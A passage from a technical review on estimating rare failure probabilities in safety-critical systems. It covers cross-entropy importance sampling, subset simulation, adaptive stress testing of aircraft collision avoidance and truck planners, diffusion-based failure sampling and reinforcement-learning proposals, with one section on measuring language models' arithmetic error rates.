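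Their theory explains why the problem worsens with each round. Suppose the disturbance model has d dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction, and let λ be the smallest variance of the current proposal in any direction. In the cases they analyse, the fit can require more than about d^(1/λ) runs. For 100 dimensions, this is 10,000 runs when λ is 0.5 and 100 million when λ is 0.25. The algorithm makes the proposal narrower as it goes, and in the normal example the first refit of the spread reduces the variance from 1 to 0.17. A narrower proposal resembles the failure distribution more closely, but the next fit can then require far more runs. Errors from one round also carry over into the next.

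These thresholds describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows, and a tester can't use them to plan a particular study. The theorem also assumes that the failure probability does not shrink towards zero, which leaves out the rare failures that matter most. Under the same assumption, plain simulation should in theory do better than importance sampling in high dimensions. According to the paper, experiments contradict this and a theoretical explanation is still missing. An earlier theorem, in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes* (Beh, Shadmi and Simatos, 2023), guarantees that it is enough for the number of samples in each round to grow as some power of the dimension, but doesn't give the power.

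A practical remedy is to refit the spread in only one direction and leave it at 1 in all the others. Beh and colleagues chose the direction from the origin to the current centre of the proposal. The method then gave satisfactory estimates on two of the three problems and did better on the third, which remained difficult. The remedy relies on only a few directions mattering for failure, which may be true of a bridge under load but is harder to establish for several vehicles that react to one another.

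### Several failure modes

A single normal distribution also fits badly when a system fails in several ways. If the sensor error in the normal example causes a failure above 4 or below −4, the most dangerous runs lie equally far from zero on both sides. Their average is zero, so a proposal with a fixed spread stays centred there. If random variation in the samples shifts the proposal towards one side, it may settle there and miss half the failure probability.

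The usual solution is a mixture of several distributions, each of which can cover one failure mode. But the tester has to choose the number of components before knowing how many modes exist. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, start with 20 components and remove the redundant ones during the search. They also draw the first runs from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal one, and gradually replace it as the search approaches the failures. They replace the sharp threshold in step 2 with a smooth function, taken from an earlier improved version of the method, that gives every run some influence on the fit.

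The comparison between the new method and that improved version used 1,000 runs per round and 50 repetitions. On a problem with four failure modes, at the rarest setting tabulated, the new method's average estimate was within 1.5% of the true value after about three rounds. The improved version was off by 3.7% with two components and by 58% with four, and it needed two to four times as many rounds. Adding components can therefore make the estimate worse, even when their number matches the number of modes.

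Their second test had three modes, one of them easy to miss. The older version with three components missed it, and its average estimate was 24% off. Its 50 estimates differed from one another by only about 7%, so repeating the procedure would have falsely reassured a tester. The new method was 8% off, with more scatter, and its error had grown from 0.3% as the failures became rarer. Both tests had only two random inputs, and a third, on a vibrating structure, had ten. These tests don't show whether the heavy-tailed search would find hidden modes among hundreds of inputs.

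### Subset simulation

The main alternative is subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, which uses a series of thresholds instead of importance weights. The tester writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. In the normal example, the chance of exceeding 4 equals the chance of exceeding 1.28, times the chance of exceeding 2.33 given that the disturbance exceeds 1.28, and so on through thresholds of 3.09, 3.72 and 4. The first four factors are 0.1 each and the last is 0.317, which gives 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. At each level, the tester keeps the runs that passed the threshold and makes small random changes to them, accepting only changes that stay past the threshold and follow the disturbance model. A failure ten times rarer adds just one level. The tester never divides by the density of a proposal, so subset simulation avoids the unequal weights that importance sampling can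 produce in many dimensions. However, runs derived from the same survivor resemble one another, which increases the error. Even if all the runs were independent, 1,000 runs at each of the five levels would give a relative error of about 20%, whereas the cross-entropy method reached 10% with 3,450 runs. Subset simulation can also miss a failure mode if the runs leading to it do not look dangerous at the early thresholds.

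### Error rates of language models

The cross-entropy method has also been applied to language models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often these models get easy arithmetic problems wrong. They took nine school problems and turned the names and numbers into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. The disturbance model treated all versions as equally likely. To filter out accidental errors, the researchers had each model answer several times and took the majority answer.

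The method suits this task because the errors were concentrated on particular values. In one problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35. A proposal that draws such values more often produces far more failures, and adjusting each variable separately is enough to create one.

Because an answer is either right or wrong, Kim and colleagues had no near misses to rank. They therefore fitted each new proposal to actual failures and left it unchanged after a round with no failures. They also drew between 10% and 50% of the final runs from the original distribution. With a 10% share, no importance weight can exceed 10, so even a bad proposal needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain sampling, a guarantee that O'Kelly's team did not have.

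The reduction in runs ranged from none to 156-fold. For most combinations of problem and model it was more than twofold, counting the runs used for the search. The largest reduction was for the Gemini model with a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four, the same model and problem showed almost no reduction, because scattered errors hid the systematic ones. These figures are for the best search settings in each case, which a tester would not know in advance.

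The researchers had stored many answers to every version of every problem, so they could check their 99% intervals against a billion plain draws. The intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. Few studies of driving software can make such a check. The estimates also distinguished models that look equally good on ordinary benchmarks. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.025% of cases and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 0.061%.

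All three models were small, and the method had nothing to learn from when a model made no mistakes. In those cases, a million runs without a failure gave only an upper limit of about 5 in a million on the failure probability. Plain sampling would have given the same limit.

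## What does adaptive stress testing find?

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It chooses the disturbances one step at a time while the simulation runs, whereas the cross-entropy method fixes its proposal before each batch of runs. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to test a new collision avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers have since used it on software for small drones, cars and trucks.

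### The search and its reward

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the problem as follows:

maximise p(x₁|s₁) × p(x₂|s₂) × … × p(x_T|s_T), provided that the trajectory ends in failure

As before, x_t is the disturbance and s_t is the state of the simulation at step t. Without the failure condition, the search would return an uneventful run. The condition alone would be of little use, because a tester can almost always force a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the truck's lane at the last moment, and no driving software could prevent the crash. Lee and colleagues maximise the likelihood so that the search favours failures that could plausibly happen.

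Trying every sequence of disturbances is not feasible. Even with only ten possible disturbances per step, a run of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ sequences. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm repeats a task many times and learns which choices bring the highest total reward. Here the algorithm chooses the disturbances, and the reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
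- a penalty if the run ends safely, equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft
- at every earlier step, the logarithm of the density of the chosen disturbance

The logarithms turn the product above into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. If three disturbances have densities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their logarithms add up to −4.6, the logarithm of the product 0.01. The miss distance serves the same purpose as the danger score in the cross-entropy method.

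The bonus and the penalty together must outweigh any difference in log-likelihood between failing and safe runs. Otherwise the algorithm will get a higher reward by producing likely, safe runs. The reward doesn't depend on a failure's severity, so once the algorithm has found a failure, it spends the rest of the search looking for a more likely one.

### Searching a simulator that hides its state

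A search often needs to return to a promising moment in a run and try a different continuation. Lee and colleagues could not jump straight to that moment, because their collision avoidance software was a compiled program that carried information from one second to the next in memory they could not read or reset. They controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A seed is a number that determines the random draws that follow it, so they could return to the same moment by replaying the same seeds from the start.

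Their algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by game-playing programs to look ahead. It stores the seed sequences it has tried as a branching tree. Each run goes as follows:

1. Start from the initial state. At each branching point, either try a new random seed or repeat an earlier one.
2. When repeating, choose the seed with the highest average reward so far, plus a bonus for seeds with few trials.
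3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards, update the averages along the path, and keep the run if it is the best so far.

A formula limits the number of new seeds so that promising seeds get repeated trials. With the settings used for aircraft, a point has about 25 different seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

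Each new seed makes the simulator draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, so testers don't have to give the algorithm access to the disturbances. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm cannot take a dangerous turn and make it slightly tighter. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning can choose disturbances directly. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues found in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* that this approach significantly outperformed tree search in tests of collision avoidance software for small drones.

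### Near mid-air collisions

The aircraft system was a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Both systems track nearby aircraft and advise the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The failure event was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

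The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres. Each simulated pilot flew as intended until an advisory arrived, continued for five seconds, or three for later advisories, and then complied exactly. The sensors made no random errors. For encounters between two aircraft, the researchers drew 100 starting states from a statistical model of US airspace that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data. They ran 2,000 simulations from each state to search for a failure.

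The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In the other 82, a failure may have been impossible from the starting state, or the search may have missed one. The researchers also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. Monte Carlo found no failures at any of the time limits they tried, while tree search found more as the limit increased.

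Several failures depended on the pilot's delay in responding to advisories. In one, ACAS X advised the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot's second delay left too little time to avoid a near mid-air collision, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

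In other failures, a pilot initially manoeuvred hard against the advisory, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues think these cases are even rarer than in their model, partly because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator leaves out. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene sooner, but it would then have issued more alerts in ordinary flight.

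### Three aircraft and conflicting messages

The three-aircraft tests began with the aircraft evenly spaced around a circle and heading for its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. Using 1,000 runs per search, the researchers found failures in 25 of 100 encounters.

The most useful result concerned coordination. When ACAS X issues an advisory, it sends a message to nearby aircraft so that their systems don't choose the same vertical direction. These messages coordinate only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, one may receive a message from one neighbour that rules out climbing and another from the other neighbour that rules out descending. Normally it stays level and the others fly around it.

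In the failures the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. The developers told Lee and colleagues that this was a known problem with using pairwise messages for several aircraft, and that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. The search found this design flaw without any information about how the software worked.

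### Failures that only one system has

A replacement system can be safer overall and still fail in encounters that the old system would have handled. Differential adaptive stress testing looks for such cases by running two simulators side by side, one with each system. The reward includes a bonus if the new system fails and an equal penalty if the old one does. It also decreases as the new system's miss distance grows, increases as the old system's grows, and includes the log-likelihood of both runs.

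Both simulators receive the same seeds, so the pilots behave identically until the two systems give different advice. After that, the same seed can produce different manoeuvres.

In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best trajectories from each search, and 28 of the resulting 27,000 contained such a failure. Each search took three hours on one processor, so all 2,700 would have taken one processor nearly a year. They also added a penalty for trajectories in which a pilot accelerated heavily against an advisory, because the developers already knew about failures of that kind.

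With the roles reversed, another 2,700 searches found 39 failures particular to TCAS.

| System that failed | Failing trajectories | Starting states they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X only | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS only | 39 | 22 |

The examples showed that ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before issuing an alert, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, they received no advisory and passed safely. With ACAS X, both were advised to level off, but they crossed before they could level off, and a stronger advisory in the same direction then brought them back together.

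In one TCAS failure, the advice and the pilots' delay together made two aircraft oscillate. The aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and the pilots responded each time just after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, so each response brought them together again. They crossed three times, and the third crossing was a near mid-air collision. ACAS X avoided the near collision by issuing its advice slightly earlier and not changing it.

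Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that their searches produced more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, because ordinary simulation had also shown ACAS X to be safer. It is better to compare the systems by the number of starting states than by the number of trajectories, since several trajectories from one search may be variations on the same failure. If both systems were equally likely to produce a failure in a search, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty. This is modest evidence that the search can make TCAS fail more easily, but it doesn't measure the difference in risk.

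### The separate estimates of collision risk

Lincoln Laboratory had already estimated the risk with ordinary simulation on large sets of encounters. The table gives the probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter.

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace model used in the searches | 6.0 million | 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
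| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11 × 10⁻² | 1.87 × 10⁻² | 54% |

If every encounter had equal weight, the first row would include about 1,040 near mid-air collisions with ACAS X, which would give a relative error of about 3%. The estimate for ACAS X is about a hundred times higher in the last row than in the first because the encounters are different, even though the software is the same.

When both systems face the same encounters, the difference between their failure probabilities is the probability that only TCAS fails minus the probability that only ACAS X fails. In the first row, this difference is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. The differential searches found examples of both kinds of failure, but did not estimate the probability of either. The same difference would be possible whether ACAS X alone failed in one encounter in a million or one in ten thousand.

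The find rate of 18% is about a thousand times the failure probability in the first row, although the searches used an earlier version of the prototype. The searches were designed to produce failures. Lee and colleagues chose starting states that were realistic but likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and they aimed the three aircraft at a single point. Converting the results into a risk per flight hour would require knowing how often aircraft get into such positions. From these starting states, the algorithm chose manoeuvres to cause a failure, and no importance weight corrected for this. The find rate also rose with computing time, which has no effect on the failure probability.

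### A density is not a probability

Lee and colleagues give a likelihood for each failure they describe. For the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, the likelihood is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is a probability density, not a probability, and must be multiplied by the size of a range of disturbances to give one. When the disturbances are continuous, any single exact trajectory has a probability of zero.

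A density's value also depends on its units. Suppose a trajectory includes 80 random vertical speeds, one per second for each of two aircraft over 40 seconds. Measuring the speeds in metres per second instead of feet per second multiplies the density by about 3.28 for each speed, or 10⁴¹ in total, although the flight is the same.

For this reason, densities can rank trajectories only if the trajectories have the same number and kinds of random inputs. The failure with density 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ occurred after 36 seconds. Another, with density 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, took 48 seconds and therefore included more random inputs. Its higher density doesn't show that it is more likely. The three-aircraft coordination failure had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which can't be compared with either of them.

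Even when densities are measured in the same units, the peak with the highest density may contain very little of the probability. Suppose a system has two failure modes, A and B, that depend on a single disturbance, and the density is constant within each mode.

| Failure mode | Density | Width of the failing range | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |

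Suppose a system has two failure modes, A and B. Mode B has a tenth of the density of mode A but is a thousand times as wide, so it is a hundred times as probable. A search for the most likely failure trajectory would return A, which accounts for about 1% of the risk, so repairing only A would hardly change the failure probability.

A thousandfold difference is not extreme when a trajectory contains many disturbances, because a failure mode's volume scales with the product of its widths. With 80 random numbers, a failure mode that is 9% wider in each has about a thousand times the volume.

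Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) write in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that knowing the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of failures, since no other failure is more likely. The bound applies to each failure trajectory separately, not to their total probability. It holds only if the search has found the global maximum. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a local maximum, which no small change improves even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

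### Sampling many failures

To learn about mode B as well as mode A, a tester needs a sample of failures in roughly their natural proportions. Diffusion-based failure sampling is designed to produce such a sample. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, first train the network on ordinary runs. In each round, they use it to generate disturbances at various levels of danger between the current threshold and failure. They simulate these disturbances, tighten the threshold so that the most dangerous 30% to 50% of the runs meet it, and retrain the network on dangerous runs from all rounds so far.

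This resembles the cross-entropy method, but the network can represent far more complicated distributions than a normal curve. However, the training does not weight the runs by p/q, so the failures may not occur in the right proportions. The researchers checked the proportions on problems where it was practical to collect 1,000 failures by plain simulation.

One problem involved a simulated lunar lander with noise in its position and orientation readings, where failure meant missing the landing pad. Two billion plain runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor, gave a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Another problem involved an automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, with a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. In the table, coverage is the share of the 1,000 true failures with at least one generated sample nearby.

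| Problem | Method | Find rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy, two components | 0% | none |
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy, two components | 42% | 34% |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, the find rate of adaptive stress testing was about 1.6 million times the failure probability, but because of mode collapse, its failures resembled only 3% of the true ones. The lander can drift off to either side of the pad, and rewarding the search for a single best trajectory does not encourage exploration of both sides. Mode collapse doesn't matter much to a tester who wants one likely example, which is what the method was designed to find, but it would seriously mislead a tester who used the sample to describe how the lander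 fails in general.

### A commercial truck planner

Most published tests of these methods used simple driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling on the commercial planning software of the trucking company Torc Robotics. In the test scenario, a vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the disturbances were errors in the vehicle's perceived position. These errors had a mean of zero and grew with distance.

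| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-density of failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

A standard simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of plain runs, so the commercial planner was a much harder test. But by the rule of three, the planner's 2,000 safe runs show only that its failure probability for this cut-in, under this noise, is below about 0.15%. The other two rows don't narrow this down, because the study applied no importance weights to them.

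The stress-testing find rate depended heavily on the search settings, ranging from 3% to 100% in preliminary trials of 300 runs each with the same planner and noise model. Raising the fixed penalty for runs without a collision from 500 to 10,000 increased the find rate from 45% to 96% but lowered the average log-density of the failures from −2,465 to −5,360, because the likelihood of the disturbances counted for less in the search.

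The diffusion method found much more likely failures than adaptive stress testing, which is meant to find the most likely one. Their log densities differed by about 1,380 nats, a factor of around 10⁶⁰⁰ in density. These are again densities rather than probabilities, and each sum of log densities stops at the collision, so runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable. Still, Warner and colleagues also saw wasted disturbances in the stress-testing failures. A collision required an error to the left, but the algorithm first added unnecessary errors to the right.

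The stress-testing failures also resembled one another, particularly in their sideways errors, while the diffusion method's failures were more varied. This similarity was somewhat useful for diagnosis. The researchers grouped the failures, computed a typical error pattern for each group and fed these patterns back into the simulator, where they caused collisions in every scenario tested. This gives engineers a specific perception error to look for. The trained search also caused a collision in every run when the cut-in distance was five metres longer or shorter.

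In the truck study, the diffusion method's find rate was far below the 67% or more it achieved on the lander and the F-16. The study trained it on 1,000 runs, while the other two problems each had a budget of 100,000. Each collision it found cost about 52 cents in computing, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

Warner and colleagues treated their noise as an upper limit set by a safety requirement, and did not measure the truck's real sensor errors. They expect a truck with better sensors to be at least as safe, which assumes that the planner never does worse when the errors get smaller. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested eight open autopilots for properties such as whether passing a harder test implies passing easier ones, and most of the autopilots did not have them.

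Nine of the diffusion runs ended in a collision. The researchers classified four of these as unavoidable because avoiding them would have required braking harder than the truck's maximum of 7 metres per second squared. They attributed the other five to the planner.

The classification depends on when the required braking exceeded that limit, which was on average only 0.23 seconds before impact. If the other vehicle had just entered the truck's lane, the collision was unavoidable. If it had been there for some time, a planner that braked earlier might have avoided the collision, and the failure would be classified as the planner's.

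### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Li and colleagues argue that most tests built around dangerous scenarios suffer from *false rejection*, in which a vehicle fails the test through no fault of its software. A search that controls the surrounding traffic can easily create a situation that the vehicle's brakes and steering cannot handle. Li and colleagues collected figures from earlier studies on how many simulated crashes were the fault of other traffic or could not be blamed on the vehicle under test.

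| How the crashes were generated | Crashes | Not the tested vehicle's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer, a tool whose traffic reacts to the tested vehicle | 192 | 79% |
| DriveFuzz, a tool that sets the traffic's paths in advance | 31 | 32% |
| Random starting positions in the CARLA driving simulator | 104 | 24% |
| Traffic controlled by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |

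The wide range suggests that the problem comes from how testers control the traffic and can be reduced. Some of these crashes may also reveal a weakness in the driving software even when another driver is at fault, because a careful driver often avoids such crashes and good software should too.

None of these figures comes from adaptive stress testing, which has a partial defence because it favours likely disturbances. This defence failed in a test by some of the method's developers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures found with the standard reward, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped, so the most likely failure was one the car could not prevent.

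One change to the reward added a bonus for failures that differed from those already found. The next 25 failures included four in which the car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed the first too closely, but pedestrians still caused the other 15. Another change, tested with one car and one pedestrian, counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal rules about safe distances and braking. In most of the failures found this way, the car had been breaking the rules for more than a quarter of the run.

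Excluding unavoidable crashes changes the failure event, and therefore the failure probability. The exclusion makes sense for an engineer who wants to find faults in the software, or for a regulator who wants to judge it fairly. But an estimate of passengers' total risk has to include the crashes that no driver could avoid.

Testers who exclude such crashes need a rule for recognising them. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) treats a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the vehicle had at least five metres of free space to the side or enough distance ahead to stop. The stopping distance assumes braking at 6.5 metres per second squared and adds a margin of 1.5 metres, which gives about 32 metres at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The formula leaves out reaction time, and the paper describes the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

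A more demanding rule compares the software with a model of a good human driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a crash against the software only if a "careful and competent" driver, a standard taken from a United Nations regulation on automated driving, would have avoided it. They trained the opposing traffic to cause such crashes. On recordings of city driving, the modeled driver would have avoided 88.7% of the resulting crashes, about twice the share for the best existing method they tested.

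The share of avoidable crashes depends on the model of the careful driver. It was 79.7% and 97.1% under two alternative models, and 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three. Only 2.2% were unavoidable under all three, so simulated traffic can challenge a vehicle without making a crash inevitable. On roundabouts, the share under the main model fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to their reference driver, which responds by braking and has fewer ways to avoid vehicles approaching from the side.

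## How is a learned search for failures turned into a probability?

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not estimate how often they happen. However, an agent trained to cause failures learns which disturbances lead to them, and a tester needs that information to build a good proposal distribution. The tester trains the agent, makes the agent's choices partly random, runs the simulator with those choices, and multiplies each failure by its importance weight.

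The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that picks a disturbance for each state of the simulation. A policy trained to find the most likely failure tends to pick the same disturbance each time the simulation reaches a given state. Used directly as a proposal, it would give zero probability to almost every other failure, which would bias the estimate. The tester therefore draws each disturbance from a distribution centred on the policy's choice. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q at each step, as before.

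A policy can respond to events during the run, unlike the fixed proposals in the cut-in and Interstate 80 studies. For example, it can leave the traffic alone until two vehicles come close.

### The ideal policy

Let V(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. If each disturbance x fully determines the next state s′, the ideal proposal at each step is

q(x|s) = p(x|s) × V(s′) / V(s)

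*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) bases one of its algorithms on this formula. At each step, the ratio p/q equals V(s)/V(s′). Multiplying these ratios over a run leaves V at the start, which is μ, divided by V at the end, which is 1 for a failure. Every run fails, so every run has a weight of exactly μ.

Suppose a truck's camera misses an obstacle with probability 0.1 in each of three frames, and the truck crashes if the camera misses it in at least two. The failure probability is 0.028. It rises to 0.19 after a miss in the first frame and falls to 0.01 after a detection. The ideal policy raises the probability of a miss in the first frame from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.19/0.028, or about 0.68. If the camera detects the obstacle in the first frame, the policy forces a miss in both remaining frames. If the camera misses it in the first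 two frames, the crash is certain, so the policy leaves the probability of a miss in the third at 0.1. A detection followed by two misses has a probability of 0.009 in operation and 0.321 under this policy. The ratio of the two is 0.028, which equals the failure probability.

In practice nobody knows V, since computing it means solving the original problem for every state. The methods below therefore approximate the ideal policy.

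### NASA's runway and drone tests

Rory Lipkis and Adrian Agogino of NASA's Ames Research Center call their method reinforcement-learning-informed sampling. They train a policy with a version of the stress-testing reward. At each step of the sampling runs, they draw a disturbance from the disturbance model with probability 5%, and otherwise from the same distribution shifted by the policy's output.

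In the earlier runway example, gusts push a landing aircraft away from the centre line over ten steps. The estimate used a policy trained on 25,000 runs and was 19% below the true value. The aircraft could miss the runway on either side, and a single policy learned both failures because each run started slightly to the left or right. But Lipkis and Agogino note that from any one starting point, even an optimal policy captures only the more likely failure.

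The 5% share limits the ratio p/q to 20 at each step, but the product of ten such ratios can still reach about 10¹³. In the arithmetic tests on language models, the researchers instead drew a share of whole runs from the original distribution, which limited each run's total weight.

Estimates from partly trained policies were consistently too low. As a safeguard, Lipkis and Agogino suggest using plain simulation to set an upper limit on μ, which is sound but weak for very rare failures. Ten million plain runs without a failure would only show that μ is below 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 750,000 times the true value in the runway example.

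Lipkis and Agogino trained a policy against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. The policy caused failures in 97% of their test runs, but they did not report a failure probability.

### Replacing the weights with a Markov chain

*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) drops importance weights because they can vary too much over long runs. The learned search only supplies a failing trajectory to start from. The algorithm then makes a random change to the disturbances and rejects it if the run becomes safe. If the run still fails, the algorithm always accepts a more likely trajectory, and accepts a less likely one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. Repeating these steps produces a *Markov chain*, in which each trajectory depends only on the one before. Over time, the chain samples failures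 in proportion to their likelihood.

A collection of failures is not enough to calculate μ, because it leaves out the safe runs. Lipkis and Agogino therefore use a series of distributions between the disturbance model and the failure distribution, each penalising distance from failure more heavily than the last. The average distance under each distribution gives the rate at which the logarithm of the total probability falls as the penalty increases. Adding up these changes across the series gives ln μ.

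The method was tested on a drone that fails if five random changes in altitude add up to a drop of more than 15 metres. The true probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹², which has a natural logarithm of −25.34. Ten million runs gave a log estimate of −25.48 with a standard error of 0.58, so the estimated probability was 13% too low and uncertain by a factor of about 1.8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates averaged about 0.7 standard errors too high.

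Working with logarithms gives a more sensible error range because the lower limit cannot fall below zero. The error was no smaller than in the runway example, which used the same number of runs on a different problem. This problem is also simple enough for the textbook method, a proposal centred on the most likely failure, which would need about 770 runs for a relative error of 10%.

Their other test used a hovering drone whose control software had a sign error that created narrow diagonal corridors where the software failed to correct the drone's position. Ten million plain runs produced no failures, but the learned search found the corridors without access to the code. Lipkis and Agogino used this example to generate failures and did not estimate their probability.

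### One proposal or several?

Corso and colleagues kept the importance weights and extended the cross-entropy method to policies. In their policy-gradient algorithm, a neural network maps each state to a distribution of disturbances. After each batch of 200 runs, the algorithm weights the most dangerous runs and adjusts the network to make their disturbances more probable in the states where they occurred. A second, value-based algorithm learns an approximation of V and uses it to build the ideal policy.

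The test system was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller tries to keep upright for 20 steps while random torques disturb it. The rod can fall left or right, with a total probability of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the average error and its standard deviation over ten trials of 50,000 runs.

| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | −52% ± 5% | −25% ± 21% | −5% ± 48% |
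| Policy gradient | −51% ± 2% | −4% ± 12% | +2% ± 27% |
| Value-based | −56% ± 33% | −19% ± 31% | −20% ± 37% |

With one proposal, the policy-gradient method tended to find only falls to one side, even though the network's input showed which way the pendulum was leaning. When the method used two proposals, each specialised in one side. The algorithm encouraged this by assigning each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then training each proposal only on its own runs. The value-based proposals did not specialise, which may explain their larger errors.

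Part of the problem was that the normal distribution has only one peak. When the torque could take only five values, the network could favour strong pushes in both directions from the same state, and estimates from a single policy-gradient proposal were not systematically low. With continuous disturbances, a tester has to choose how many proposals to use, usually without knowing how many failure modes there are. In early trials, both of Corso and colleagues' algorithms failed when there were many disturbances at each step.

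### Training on failures that persist

Delecki and colleagues also use a neural network and a normal distribution, but they train the network with a Markov chain. Their algorithm keeps a collection of trajectories and repeats these steps:

1. For each trajectory in the collection, draw a challenger from the current proposal and store its importance weight for the final estimate.
2. Replace the old trajectory with a probability equal to the challenger's weight divided by the old one's, or always if the challenger's weight is larger.
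3. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the collection more probable.

For step 2, each weight is multiplied by a smooth factor that is close to 1 for clear failures and close to 0 for clearly safe runs. Without this smoothing, the chain could not move until the proposal produced a failure.

Here a run with a very large weight stays in the collection for many rounds, because few new runs can replace it, whereas in an ordinary weighted fit it would dominate one update and then be discarded with its batch. If the proposal rarely produces falls to the left, any that occur have large weights and keep shifting the network towards that side. The chain must still first find at least one near miss or failure on the left.

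Delecki and colleagues compared their method with three others on four simulated systems. The crosswalk test disturbed a pedestrian's movements and the car's perception of them. The collision avoidance test disturbed the vertical speed of an intruding aircraft. The F-16 test introduced sensor errors that affected the ground-avoidance system.

| System | True failure probability | Steps | Disturbances per step | Failures expected in 50,000 plain runs |
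|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 1 | 1.1 |
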